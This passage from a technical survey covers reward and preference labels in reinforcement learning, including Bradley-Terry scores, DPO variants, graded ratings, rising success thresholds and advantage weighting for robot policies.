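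Zhou and Levine's results support measuring an action's quality relative to the situation. They also trained a policy conditioned on the expected return of each action, without subtracting the expected return of the situation. It succeeded 27.5 percent of the time with one cube and 20.5 percent in Scene, while the policy conditioned on the advantage reached more than 90 percent in both. The value function had already averaged over outcomes, so luck can't explain this gap. A high expected return mostly indicates an easy situation, so the label, like one based on a dataset-wide threshold, gives little information about which action to choose.

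### Several labels at once

A single advantage label combines everything that made an action better than expected. In RECAP, an action can get a positive label because it speeds up the task or because it avoids a failure, and conditioning the policy on that label can't select for one without the other.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later robot model with separate labels for these qualities. Each training episode has a quality grade from 1 to 5 and a length rounded to the nearest 500 steps, so an episode of 1,900 steps is labeled "2000 steps". Shorter segments are labeled for whether the robot made a mistake, such as failing to grasp an object. People assign the grades and mark the mistakes, while the length comes from the recording. When the robot is running, the prompt can specify high quality, high speed and no mistakes.

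The labels let the model train on failures and on attempts by earlier robots that had practised with reinforcement learning. It matches specialised models at making espresso without training for that task, although its prompts also contain more detailed instructions and can include pictures of the next subgoal. Like return labels, the grade and length describe whole episodes, so a clumsy action in a lucky episode still gets a 5. The mistake label can correct this, but only for errors that a person notices.

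## Comparisons, graded preferences and ratings

People who judge language model responses usually say only which of two is better. This rounds the difference in quality to one bit, its sign, so a slightly better response and a far better one get the same label.

### Recovering a gap from disagreement

The size of the difference can survive the rounding if judges sometimes disagree. The Bradley-Terry model, on which most preference training relies, gives each response a score r and assumes that

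P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The Bradley–Terry model describes a judge who adds random noise to the difference between two responses' scores before rounding it, as in dithering. If a share p of judges prefers response A to response B, A's score minus B's is log(p/(1 − p)).

| Share preferring A | Gap in scores |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
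| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | Infinite |

Score gaps add, so if A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, A's score is 2.20 above C's, and A should beat C 90 percent of the time.

If every judge prefers A to B, their choices record only the order. The model then estimates an infinite gap between the two, whether A is slightly or vastly better. In a small sample, judges can also agree by chance. If 80 percent of people prefer A, five randomly chosen judges will all choose A about one time in three.

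Most datasets contain only one judgment per pair (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*), so each pair looks unanimous on its own. A reward model can still estimate the reward gap between answers by pooling similar pairs. If people choose the answer that cites a source in 70 percent of otherwise similar pairs, the model learns that citing a source adds about 0.85 to the reward.

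All this holds only if judges disagree because the responses are close. Suppose 60 percent of people strongly prefer short answers and 40 percent strongly prefer long ones. Everyone sees a large difference, but the formula gives a gap of 0.41, as if the answers were nearly equal. Asking the same people again would distinguish strong disagreement from near-equality, because people with firm tastes repeat their choices, while people who see little difference often change them. Preference datasets rarely include such repeats.

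A Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably people prefer a response, which is only sometimes a good guide to how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the better response in both cases, so the gaps in score are similar, even though the second improvement matters far more.

### What hard labels do in DPO

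In a DPO pair, let w be the preferred response and l the rejected one. The margin

m = β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]

measures how far the policy π has shifted towards w and away from l, compared with the reference policy π₀. DPO minimises −log σ(m), which pushes the margin up with strength 1 − σ(m). The strength is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, but it never reaches zero.

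If a pair always has the same label, its margin grows without limit, whether the true gap is large or small. If 20 percent of the labels go the other way, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that such one-sided labels disable the KL penalty, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability for any value of β. With one label per pair, this can happen even if many people would have chosen the losing response. They suggest that training with a separate reward model is less affected, because regularization keeps the reward model's scores finite. DPO runs also stop long before the margin becomes infinite, but the final margin depends on the length of training as well as the labels.

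The margin can grow even as the preferred response becomes less likely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. If log π(w) falls by 1 and log π(l) falls by 5, the margin still rises by 4β, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has judged.

### Soft labels, offsets, ties and a bounded loss

Several methods change the loss to limit the margin or to account for how strong each preference is. The table shows each method's loss for one pair and the margin that minimizes it. Except for IPO's, these losses also work for reward models if m is the difference between two scores.

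| Method | Loss | Best margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label | −log σ(m) | No limit |
| Soft label p | −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m) | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Weight s | −s log σ(m) | No limit |
| Offset Δ | −log σ(m − Δ) | No limit |
| Tie with threshold t | −log[σ(t − m) − σ(−t − m)] | 0 |
| Grade between thresholds a and b | −log[σ(b − m) − σ(a − m)] | (a + b)/2 |
| IPO | (m − ½)² | ½ |

Soft labels give the preferred response a probability of winning instead of treating its win as certain. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give example probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". The best margins are then 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Someone has to choose these probabilities, and a poor choice gives the wrong margins.

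Weights and offsets make strong preferences count for more, but they don't limit how far a weak preference can widen the gap between two responses' scores. Llama 2's developers tried offsets of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades of preference, from strongest to weakest. When the gap is already 3, the loss still widens it in both cases, with a gradient of 0.5 for a pair with an offset of 3 and about 0.05 for a pair with no offset.

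In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) based the offset on the difference between the two responses' scores. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared runs by average reward and KL divergence from the starting model. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, all the runs that no other run beat on both measures used an offset. With 7,500 pairs, 66 percent of such runs did.

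An explicit tie pulls the margin towards zero. If t is log 2, two equally good responses each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. With a margin of 2, the better response wins 79 percent of the time, ties 15 percent and loses 6 percent. The loss for a win in this model is the offset loss with Δ = t, so the margin still has no limit for a pair that never ties.

Afsharrad and colleagues extend the tie model to more grades and learn the thresholds from the data. If "slightly better" covers score gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, that label pulls the gap towards 1. Only the most extreme grade in each direction puts no limit on the size of the gap. Training also needs a small penalty on the size of the thresholds, because otherwise scores and thresholds could grow together indefinitely.

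IPO, the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, maximises the probability of beating another response, minus a KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. In the form shown in the table, the best margin for a unanimous pair is ½, which DPO would reach if 62 percent of the labels favoured w. This target stops the margin from growing without limit, but it is the same for every unanimous pair, so IPO still doesn't distinguish a small gap from a large one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses, so both probabilities can still drift.

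### Reward models trained on graded preferences

Llama 3's developers asked people for four grades of preference, then merged the two strongest and discarded the rest. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how such rounding affects reward models. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to estimate the probability that one response is better than the other, then trained two small reward models on either that probability or rounded versions of it.

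The rounding was random but preserved each probability on average. With levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, a probability of 0.8 became 1 in 60 percent of cases and 0.5 in the other 40 percent. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on RewardBench, which differed from the training data.

| Label | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
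| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Unrounded probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie level recovered two thirds or more of the accuracy lost to two-level labels, and two more levels added less than a point. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the four kinds of label differed by at most 0.5 points. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of finer human labels, because the simulated grades were unbiased and came from a single scorer. The two-level labels were also noisier than necessary, because random rounding often marks the worse of two close responses as the winner.

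In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25 percent ties, accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed for Llama and rose from 83.2 to 84.9 percent for Gemma. Ties had a larger effect on overconfidence. The loss measured against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. The models learned from ties that some gaps are small, which hard labels can't show. Training on ties alone failed, since a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

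Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with human grades on a seven-level scale, and tested them on two benchmarks. Learned thresholds that were symmetric around zero averaged 71.1 percent over the 12 results, compared with 69.4 for weights, 69.1 for offsets and 66.8 for soft labels. These thresholds did best in 7 of the 12. When the method learned separate thresholds for "better" and "worse", the average fell to 67.6 percent, below both weights and offsets.

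The graded version made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the version with hard labels. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score gap in those errors fell by 87 percent, and conclude that the remaining errors are mostly close calls. That conclusion needs more support, because the penalty on thresholds also affects the scale of the scores, and halving every score would halve the gaps without making any error a closer call.

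The graded model predicted the exact grade for 29.7 percent of 448 unseen pairs and came within one grade for 72.5 percent. When the researchers instead fitted thresholds to reward models they had already trained, the best results were 16.1 percent for exact grades and 48.7 percent for within one grade.

Moving every training label by one grade hardly affected accuracy on RewardBench. It stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original labels. Learned thresholds can compensate for a rater who consistently grades too high or too low. But the result also suggests that the exact grade matters little for ranking responses, at least on this benchmark.

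### Rating one clip at a time

A judge can also rate each behaviour separately. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed people one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and trained a reward model on their ratings. They sorted the clips by predicted reward, then set the thresholds between ratings so that each rating covered as many clips as the person had given it. If a person rated five of ten clips "bad", three "fair" and two "good", the lowest threshold would fall between the fifth- and sixth-lowest predictions. The thresholds therefore differ between harsh and lenient raters.

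In a study by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot using between two and eight classes, with three training runs for each number of classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that with too many classes, people can't attach a clear meaning to each and rate less consistently.

Simulated raters, which don't get confused, gave mixed results. On a walking task, more classes helped, and ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons. On a four-legged robot task, two or three classes beat comparisons, but more classes hurt performance. The simulated thresholds were evenly spaced over all possible rewards, so most of the clips may have fallen into a few classes, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

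In a study with 20 volunteers, people gave about 14 two-class ratings per minute but 8.7 comparisons. Both kinds of label carry at most one bit, so ratings could supply about 60 percent more information in the same time. Robots trained on ratings performed similarly to or better than those trained on comparisons. But when most clips earn the same rating, the ratings can't rank them, while a judge comparing two good clips could still say which is better.

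### Thumbs up and thumbs down

KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, trains a language model on single responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It takes its name from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If r = log(π(y)/π₀(y)) for a response y, KTO maximises

σ(β(r − z₀)) for a thumbs-up and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a thumbs-down.

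The reference point z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the average of r over the policy's own responses. A liked response counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than this average. Computing z₀ exactly would require slow sampling, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to the next prompt and averaging r over these mismatched pairs. If the r values are 0.3, −0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.3. KTO replaces a negative average with zero.

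If the policy makes all responses in the batch more likely by the same factor, whatever the prompt, the estimate of z₀ rises along with r, and the liked responses gain nothing relative to it. But training treats z₀ as a constant within each step, so z₀ affects only how strongly each example changes the policy.

KTO and DPO differ most on labels that contradict the policy. At a margin of −4, DPO weights the update by 0.98, while KTO weights it by only 0.02 when a liked response is equally far below KTO's reference point. Such examples therefore barely change the policy under KTO. This helps if the labels are wrong, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also keep the policy from learning from difficult examples it needs.

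To compare KTO with DPO, the researchers split each preference pair into one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 percent on GSM8K after KTO and 40.0 percent after DPO. With only one response from each pair, KTO reached 50.0 percent. The shape of KTO's curve mattered more than its reference point. Replacing the curve σ with log σ, which DPO uses, lowered the score to 42.5 percent, while removing the reference point z₀ lowered it to 49.5 percent.

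These results show that a policy can learn well from unpaired one-bit labels. They don't show whether it can learn well from absolute judgments, because the labels came from comparisons. Even when both responses to a prompt were good, one of them got a thumbs-down.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons recording only which response is better can't identify the best model, however many are collected. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a poetry prompt. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other cares more about poetry. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data selects the same model for both and is wrong for one of them.

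Such trade-offs occur in practice. During one DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27 of 100 validation prompts. The proof doesn't apply to the noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry model, because they reveal more than a ranking. However, disagreement between judges still doesn't measure how important a prompt is.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 answers. Each answer took about 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. The training loss is (m − v)², where v is the stated amount divided by that person's standard deviation. It resembles IPO's loss but gives every pair its own target.

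In the first experiment, the algorithm chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, so people could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favored the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in 44 of them training on amounts favored the model people preferred.

In the second, a reward model supplied exact gaps, and training on them produced a 50 percent higher average reward than training on only their signs. These gaps contained no human error, so the 50 percent gain is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

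The evidence is weaker when the strengths of preference come from real people. On unseen pairs, the new method and DPO both favored the preferred response about 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Weighting the pairs by the stated strengths raised the figure to 56.7 percent for the new method and 52.8 percent for DPO. DPO did better on differences of style, at 66.7 percent to the new method's 55.6 percent. This pattern fits the theory, because the new method is supposed to give up small improvements in exchange for large ones.

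### How consistent are human ratings?

The usual objection to asking for amounts or scores is that people use scales differently, and the same person may use a scale differently over time. White and colleagues expect tired raters to become less consistent, although they didn't measure this. Dividing each person's answers by their standard deviation makes the spreads equal, but it removes real differences if one person judged more serious cases. The amounts were also hypothetical payments.

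Clear instructions can help raters agree. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1 to 5 for responses in 47 language varieties, using screened raters and written criteria for each grade. Their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An earlier multilingual dataset with grades from 0 to 2 reached 0.54, although it measured different qualities.

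Whitehouse and colleagues also found that language models grade more reliably when they see two responses side by side, even if they still give each one its own score. They inferred a win, loss or tie from the two scores and checked it against human ratings. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 41.7 percent when it graded the responses separately to 59.2 percent when it saw them together, and seven other models also improved.

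None of this shows that a person who rates one improvement at 5 and another at 1 considers the first five times as valuable. Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment is the most direct evidence that such numbers help despite their errors, but it covers only small choices between two models.

### Rejecting every response

Comparisons have no zero point. Adding 10 to the score of every response leaves all Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, so a reward model trained on them can't tell whether the best response is any good. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, supply a zero point by letting the judge reject all the responses. They set the score of rejection to 0 and assume that

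P(choose response i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all the responses shown. A response with a positive score is more likely to be chosen than rejected when it is the only one on offer, so it counts as acceptable.

Suppose one pair of responses scores 1 and 0, and another scores −2 and −3. If judges must choose one response, they pick the better one 73 percent of the time in both pairs. If they may reject both, they do so 21 percent of the time for the first pair and 84 percent for the second.

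The share of rejections in the data has to match what judges chose. If a designer discards half the rejections to balance the data, every score rises by log 2, or 0.69, so a response that should score −0.5 scores 0.19 and looks acceptable. HelpSteer2's preference data included a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its developers removed those pairs before training.

The zero point is useful when a system samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score, because on hard prompts all of them may be bad. In a test on film reviews, more than twice as many unacceptable responses passed when the system drew 32 samples instead of one. Rho and Lee draw samples in small batches and stop when one exceeds a threshold. If none does, the system can decline to answer. With a strict setting, 70 percent fewer unacceptable responses passed, while a setting designed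 for speed made generation 22 percent faster on average.

A zero point doesn't settle the trade-offs between prompts, which are what concern Whitfill and Slocum. Judges may accept a mediocre poem more readily than a mediocre medical answer, so zero can represent a different standard for each prompt. Subtracting a constant from all scores for one prompt also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The rejection option helps a system decide whether to return a response, but choosing between a better poem and a safer medical answer still requires a common scale.

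## Changing thresholds and granularity during training

A reward that suits an untrained policy rarely suits it later in training. Recomputing percentile thresholds raises them without any planned schedule, but a designer can also decide in advance how the reward will change. The table distinguishes three such schedules, which are easy to confuse because each ends with a more demanding reward.

| Change during training | Problem it addresses | How it can go wrong |
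| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the threshold of a pass/fail reward | Early attempts almost never meet the final standard | The threshold rises faster than the policy improves, or beyond the point where scores are reliable |
| Add levels | Most attempts pass, so the reward no longer separates them | The new levels separate attempts that differ only by scorer error |
| Replace a graded reward with pass/fail | The policy collects partial credit without finishing the task | Successes are still too rare to learn from |

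### When to raise a threshold

The variance of a pass/fail reward with pass rate p is p(1 − p), so it peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts pass and falls to 0.09 at a pass rate of 10 or 90 percent.

Suppose a policy's scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 that stays the same during training, and the final threshold is 3. Only 0.13 percent of responses meet that threshold at first, so about 99 percent of groups of eight would tie. With a starting threshold of 0, half the responses pass. Once training has raised the average to 1.28, 90 percent pass, and raising the threshold to 1.28 brings the pass rate back to 50 percent. When the average reaches 2.56, the designer can raise the threshold a second and last time, to 3, which 33 percent of responses now meet.

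The timing of a threshold increase doesn't have to be exact, because the reward variance at a pass rate of 25 or 75 percent is still three quarters of its maximum. Raising the threshold too late wastes samples, while raising it too early can leave the policy with no successes to learn from.

### Rising cut-offs for translations

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) trained translation models with rising thresholds. The model generates a pool of translations, 100 per sentence in the German–English experiment, and a reward model scores them from 0 to 1. The model then trains on the translations that score above a threshold. The threshold rises in stages from 0.7 to as much as 0.99, while the pool stays the same.

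The average German–English reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 70.9 after ordinary supervised training and 71.9 after training on the whole pool. Training with four successively higher thresholds raised it to 77.8, and a second pool, generated by the improved model, raised it to 83.1. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much data as one pool.

Raising the threshold gradually may help because the network learns from the larger subsets first, and a real network quickly overfits a small dataset. A perfect learner would gain nothing from this, because the translations above 0.9 are the same whether or not it has already trained on those above 0.7. Gulcehre and colleagues also start each stage from the previous policy and lower the learning rate. But each stage adds 500,000 training steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

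The high thresholds also exposed the limits of the reward model. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model but ranked the versions differently than the reward model did. They rated ReST highest with one pool, although a second pool raised the reward further. The reward model sometimes scored a translation higher when it repeated a sentence, and a threshold of 0.99 could easily select for such errors.

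A single threshold can leave out the hardest sentences, so Gulcehre and colleagues also tried setting a percentile threshold for each sentence. The results were similar, and raising the threshold beyond the 90th percentile brought little further gain. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies their method and uses a binary reward for mathematics and programming. A binary reward has no intermediate thresholds to raise, so the model generates new samples in each round instead.

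### Tightening a robot's tolerance

For robots, the threshold is often a distance. In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated arm with a four-fingered hand to pick up a block and hold it within 1 cm of a target. Because an untrained policy almost never does this, training starts with a tolerance of 7.5 cm. Whenever the policy succeeds more than three times in a row, the tolerance shrinks by 10%, so it reaches 1 cm after 20 reductions.

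The space within 7.5 cm of the target has 422 times the volume of the space within 1 cm. If the block's final positions were spread evenly around the target, each reduction in the threshold would turn only 27 percent of the successes into failures. The trigger also seems reasonable, because if attempts succeed independently with probability p, the average run of successes is p/(1 − p), which equals three at a success rate of 75 percent.

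*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a similar schedule in ManipTrans, which narrows a fingertip tolerance from 6 to 4 cm while restoring gravity and normal friction. Two other projects in the survey tested training without their schedules and found the schedules essential. Those schedules changed penalties and timing, however, so the results are weak evidence about tolerances.

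Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning*, ran a more direct test. Their robot arm had to reach random positions and orientations. The tolerance followed a fixed schedule,

ε = e_end + ((s − k)/s)^α (e_start − e_end),

where k is the current training epoch, s is the length of the schedule, and α = 0.8 makes the tolerance shrink slightly more slowly at first. With a pass/fail reward, the policy never succeeded if the final tolerance applied throughout. With the schedule, it succeeded 71.5 percent of the time in simulation and 70.5 percent on a real arm.

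When failures instead received a penalty that grew with distance, the schedule raised the success rate in simulation only from 95.0 to 98.2 percent. A loose initial tolerance and a graded penalty therefore seem to solve much the same problem, and the robot needed at least one of them.

Luo and colleagues chose a fixed schedule because measuring the policy's progress takes time. But a fixed schedule keeps tightening the threshold even if the policy has stopped improving, whereas Petrenko and colleagues' rule tightens it only as the policy improves.

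Training on several tolerances can help even without a planned order. Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target within 0.02 units. Picking the tolerance for each episode at random from 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 worked better than always using 0.02, even though only a quarter of the episodes used 0.02.

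Choosing the tolerance by recent progress worked better still. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers measured success at each tolerance, then sampled tolerances in proportion to the fourth power of the recent change in success. A tolerance at which success changed twice as fast was sampled 16 times as often. This favored loose tolerances for about the first 150,000 steps and later used almost only the strictest. A drop in success counts as change, so training also returns to tolerances at which the policy is getting worse.

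Both studies give the current tolerance to the networks as an input. A hand 0.03 units from the target succeeds under a tolerance of 0.05 and fails under 0.02, so a value network without this input would be trained on contradictory values for the same position.

### Wide quality gaps first

Preference training can also move from coarse distinctions to fine ones. In *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) score generated images with a reward model and sort pairs of them into five batches by the gap between their scores. DPO training starts with the batch with the widest gaps and adds the next batch every 400 steps. This order is meant to teach the generator the obvious differences between good and bad images before the subtle ones.

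This changes the granularity during training, because two images too close to form a pair are effectively tied. Among the eight responses in the earlier example, a minimum gap of 0.5 leaves only 3 ordered pairs. A minimum of 0.25 leaves 16, a minimum of 0.1 leaves 23, and without a minimum all 28 pairs count. However, these ties don't divide the responses into separate levels. With a minimum gap of 0.25, the response at 0.48 ties with those at 0.35 and 0.61, but the response at 0.61 still ranks above the one at 0.35.

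Pairs with wide score gaps also get more reliable labels. If each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the scorer ranks 0.2 percent of pairs in the wrong order when their true scores differ by 0.4, but 36 percent when they differ by 0.05. Croitoru and colleagues therefore leave out the pairs with the narrowest gaps.

They compared this order with ordinary DPO, which samples pairs at random, for two image generators, three rewards and two sets of prompts. Training on wide gaps first gave a higher average reward in all 12 comparisons, though many of the gains were small. The table also shows how nine people rated images from 1 to 5.

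| Generator and quality rated | Before DPO | Random order | Wide gaps first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent Consistency Model, match with prompt | 2.78 | 2.85 | 3.44 |
| Stable Diffusion, match with prompt | 2.28 | 2.82 | 3.18 |
| Latent Consistency Model, attractiveness | 2.72 | 2.78 | 3.01 |
| Stable Diffusion, attractiveness | 3.51 | 2.91 | 3.66 |

In the last row, training in random order made the images less attractive to people even though it raised the attractiveness reward. Starting with wide-gap pairs avoided this decline, perhaps because the most obvious differences are less likely to come from scorer error. The batches differed from those in ordinary DPO only in the first 1,600 of 10,000 steps, so either the early order had a lasting effect or part of the gain came from leaving out the pairs with the narrowest gaps.

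Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-DPO++*, warn that a large model may overfit easy pairs early in training. Their newer method starts with fewer trainable layers and smaller LoRA adapters, then adds layers and enlarges the adapters as training moves to pairs with narrower gaps. It outperformed the original method on nine benchmarks.

A similar method for text, *Curry-DPO* (2024), reports gains of up to 7.5 percent over standard DPO. As *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes it, a judge ranks four responses to each prompt. The model then learns to prefer the best response first over the fourth, then over the third, and finally over the second. After each stage, the current policy becomes the new reference policy, whereas standard DPO keeps the original. This resets every DPO margin to zero and lets the policy move further from its starting point, so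 the gain can't be credited to the order alone.

Ranks within a prompt also hide how much the answers differ in quality. The best and worst of four good answers to one prompt may be closer than the top two answers to another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* therefore puts all pairs on one scale of difficulty, which depends on the model being trained.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) finds that narrow pairs can help, even when their order is uncertain, if the model trains on them with an ordinary supervised loss. One likely reason is that imitating a good response does little harm if the other was slightly better, whereas DPO would train the model away from the better one.

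### Adding levels once most attempts pass

These experiments are only indirect evidence about adding reward levels, because each comparison still has just two outcomes. But GRPO's formula shows how an extra level would change the advantages. Suppose a failure earns 0, an ordinary pass 1 and an excellent response 1.1. In a group of eight with four failures, two ordinary passes and two excellent responses, the advantages are −1.00, 0.90 and 1.09, respectively. If all eight pass and two are excellent, the six ordinary passes get −0.58 and the excellent ones get 1.73.

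The gap in advantage between ordinary and excellent responses therefore grows from 0.19 to 2.31, although the reward hasn't changed. Under GRPO, a designer can include a small bonus from the start, and it will matter mainly on prompts where the policy no longer fails. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the gap would be 0.1 in both groups, and the designer would have to raise the bonus later.

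The influence of an unreliable bonus grows in the same way, so its noise does the most harm once the policy has learned to pass.

### Moving from partial credit to pass/fail

Partial credit can help a policy find its first successes and later hold it back. The program from the earlier example that always prints "no" passes 60 percent of its tests. Suppose a real attempt passes all the tests 30 percent of the time and otherwise passes 20 percent of them, for an average of 44 percent. Always printing "no" gets a higher average reward if the reward is the share of tests passed, but the real attempt does better, at 0.3 against 0, if only a complete pass counts.

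The switch to a pass/fail reward has to come while the policy still makes real attempts. If the policy always prints the word by then, every response fails and the reward gives it nothing to learn from. The average graded reward can rise even as real attempts disappear, so a designer needs to track complete successes separately.

If every prompt has a success rate of 25 percent, only 10 percent of groups of eight tie, so switching to pass/fail rewards at that point would lose few groups. It would lose many more if 25 percent were an average that included prompts the policy almost never solves. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by grading failed solutions only in groups with no successes, and they switch fully to pass/fail rewards after the first quarter of training.

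Petrenko and colleagues keep partial credit but limit how much the robot can collect. The robot earns this credit only when the block gets closer to the target than at any earlier point in the attempt. If the block moves from 30 cm away to 10 cm, back to 20 cm and then to 10 cm again, the robot gets credit only for the first 20 cm of progress. Hovering near the target earns nothing more, and the robot still gets a large bonus for success.

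### Completion first, speed later

A reward can also change which distinction matters during training. A reward based only on success or failure at the end of an episode scores fast and slow successes the same. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HABC, a method that trains two predictors. One estimates the probability p that the robot will succeed from its current state. The other, trained only on successful runs, estimates how many steps remain.

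Each action then has two advantages. The completion advantage A_v is the change in the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). The speed advantage A_e is the fall in the predicted number of remaining steps, minus 1, so an action that brings the robot no closer to finishing gets −1. A gate combines them into a weight between 0 and 2:

g = 1 + tanh((1 − p) A_v + p A_e).

The policy imitates the actions in its own successful runs, each with this weight, and ignores its failed runs. Suppose an action raises the log-odds of success by 0.5 but makes no progress in time. If the chance of success was 20 percent, it rises to 29 percent, and the action gets a weight of 1.20. If the chance was already 95 percent, it rises to 97 percent, and the weight is only 0.27.

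HABC needs no schedule because its gate depends on the state. Within one batch, completion can dominate in difficult states and speed in easy ones. As the policy improves, it reaches more states with a high chance of success, so speed counts more often.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 trials for each result. The table shows success in percent.

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, initial training | HABC, best result after more rounds |
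| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36 | 60 | 92 |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44 | 78 | 88 |
| Fill a snack bag and pull the drawstring | 12 | 22 | 38 |

The middle column measures the method more fairly because all the online methods had the same training budget at that stage. The results in the last column come from training with more data and with the gate applied to human corrections too. On the snack bag, the initial gain of 10 points is only about 1.3 standard errors.

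Adding the speed predictor to a version with only the completion predictor shortened successful runs by 55, 162 and 32 frames on the three tasks. The full method also had the highest success rate on each task.

HABC also beat a simplified version of RECAP that kept only actions above an advantage threshold, which were 19 to 27 percent of the robot's own actions. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because HABC also handles human help differently. If a person intervenes, only the robot's actions after the last correction count towards the success or failure of the episode.

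The speed predictor is least reliable when successes are rare, but the gate gives it little weight in states where success looks unlikely. An overconfident completion predictor would be more harmful, because the gate would give more weight to speed before the robot could do the task reliably.
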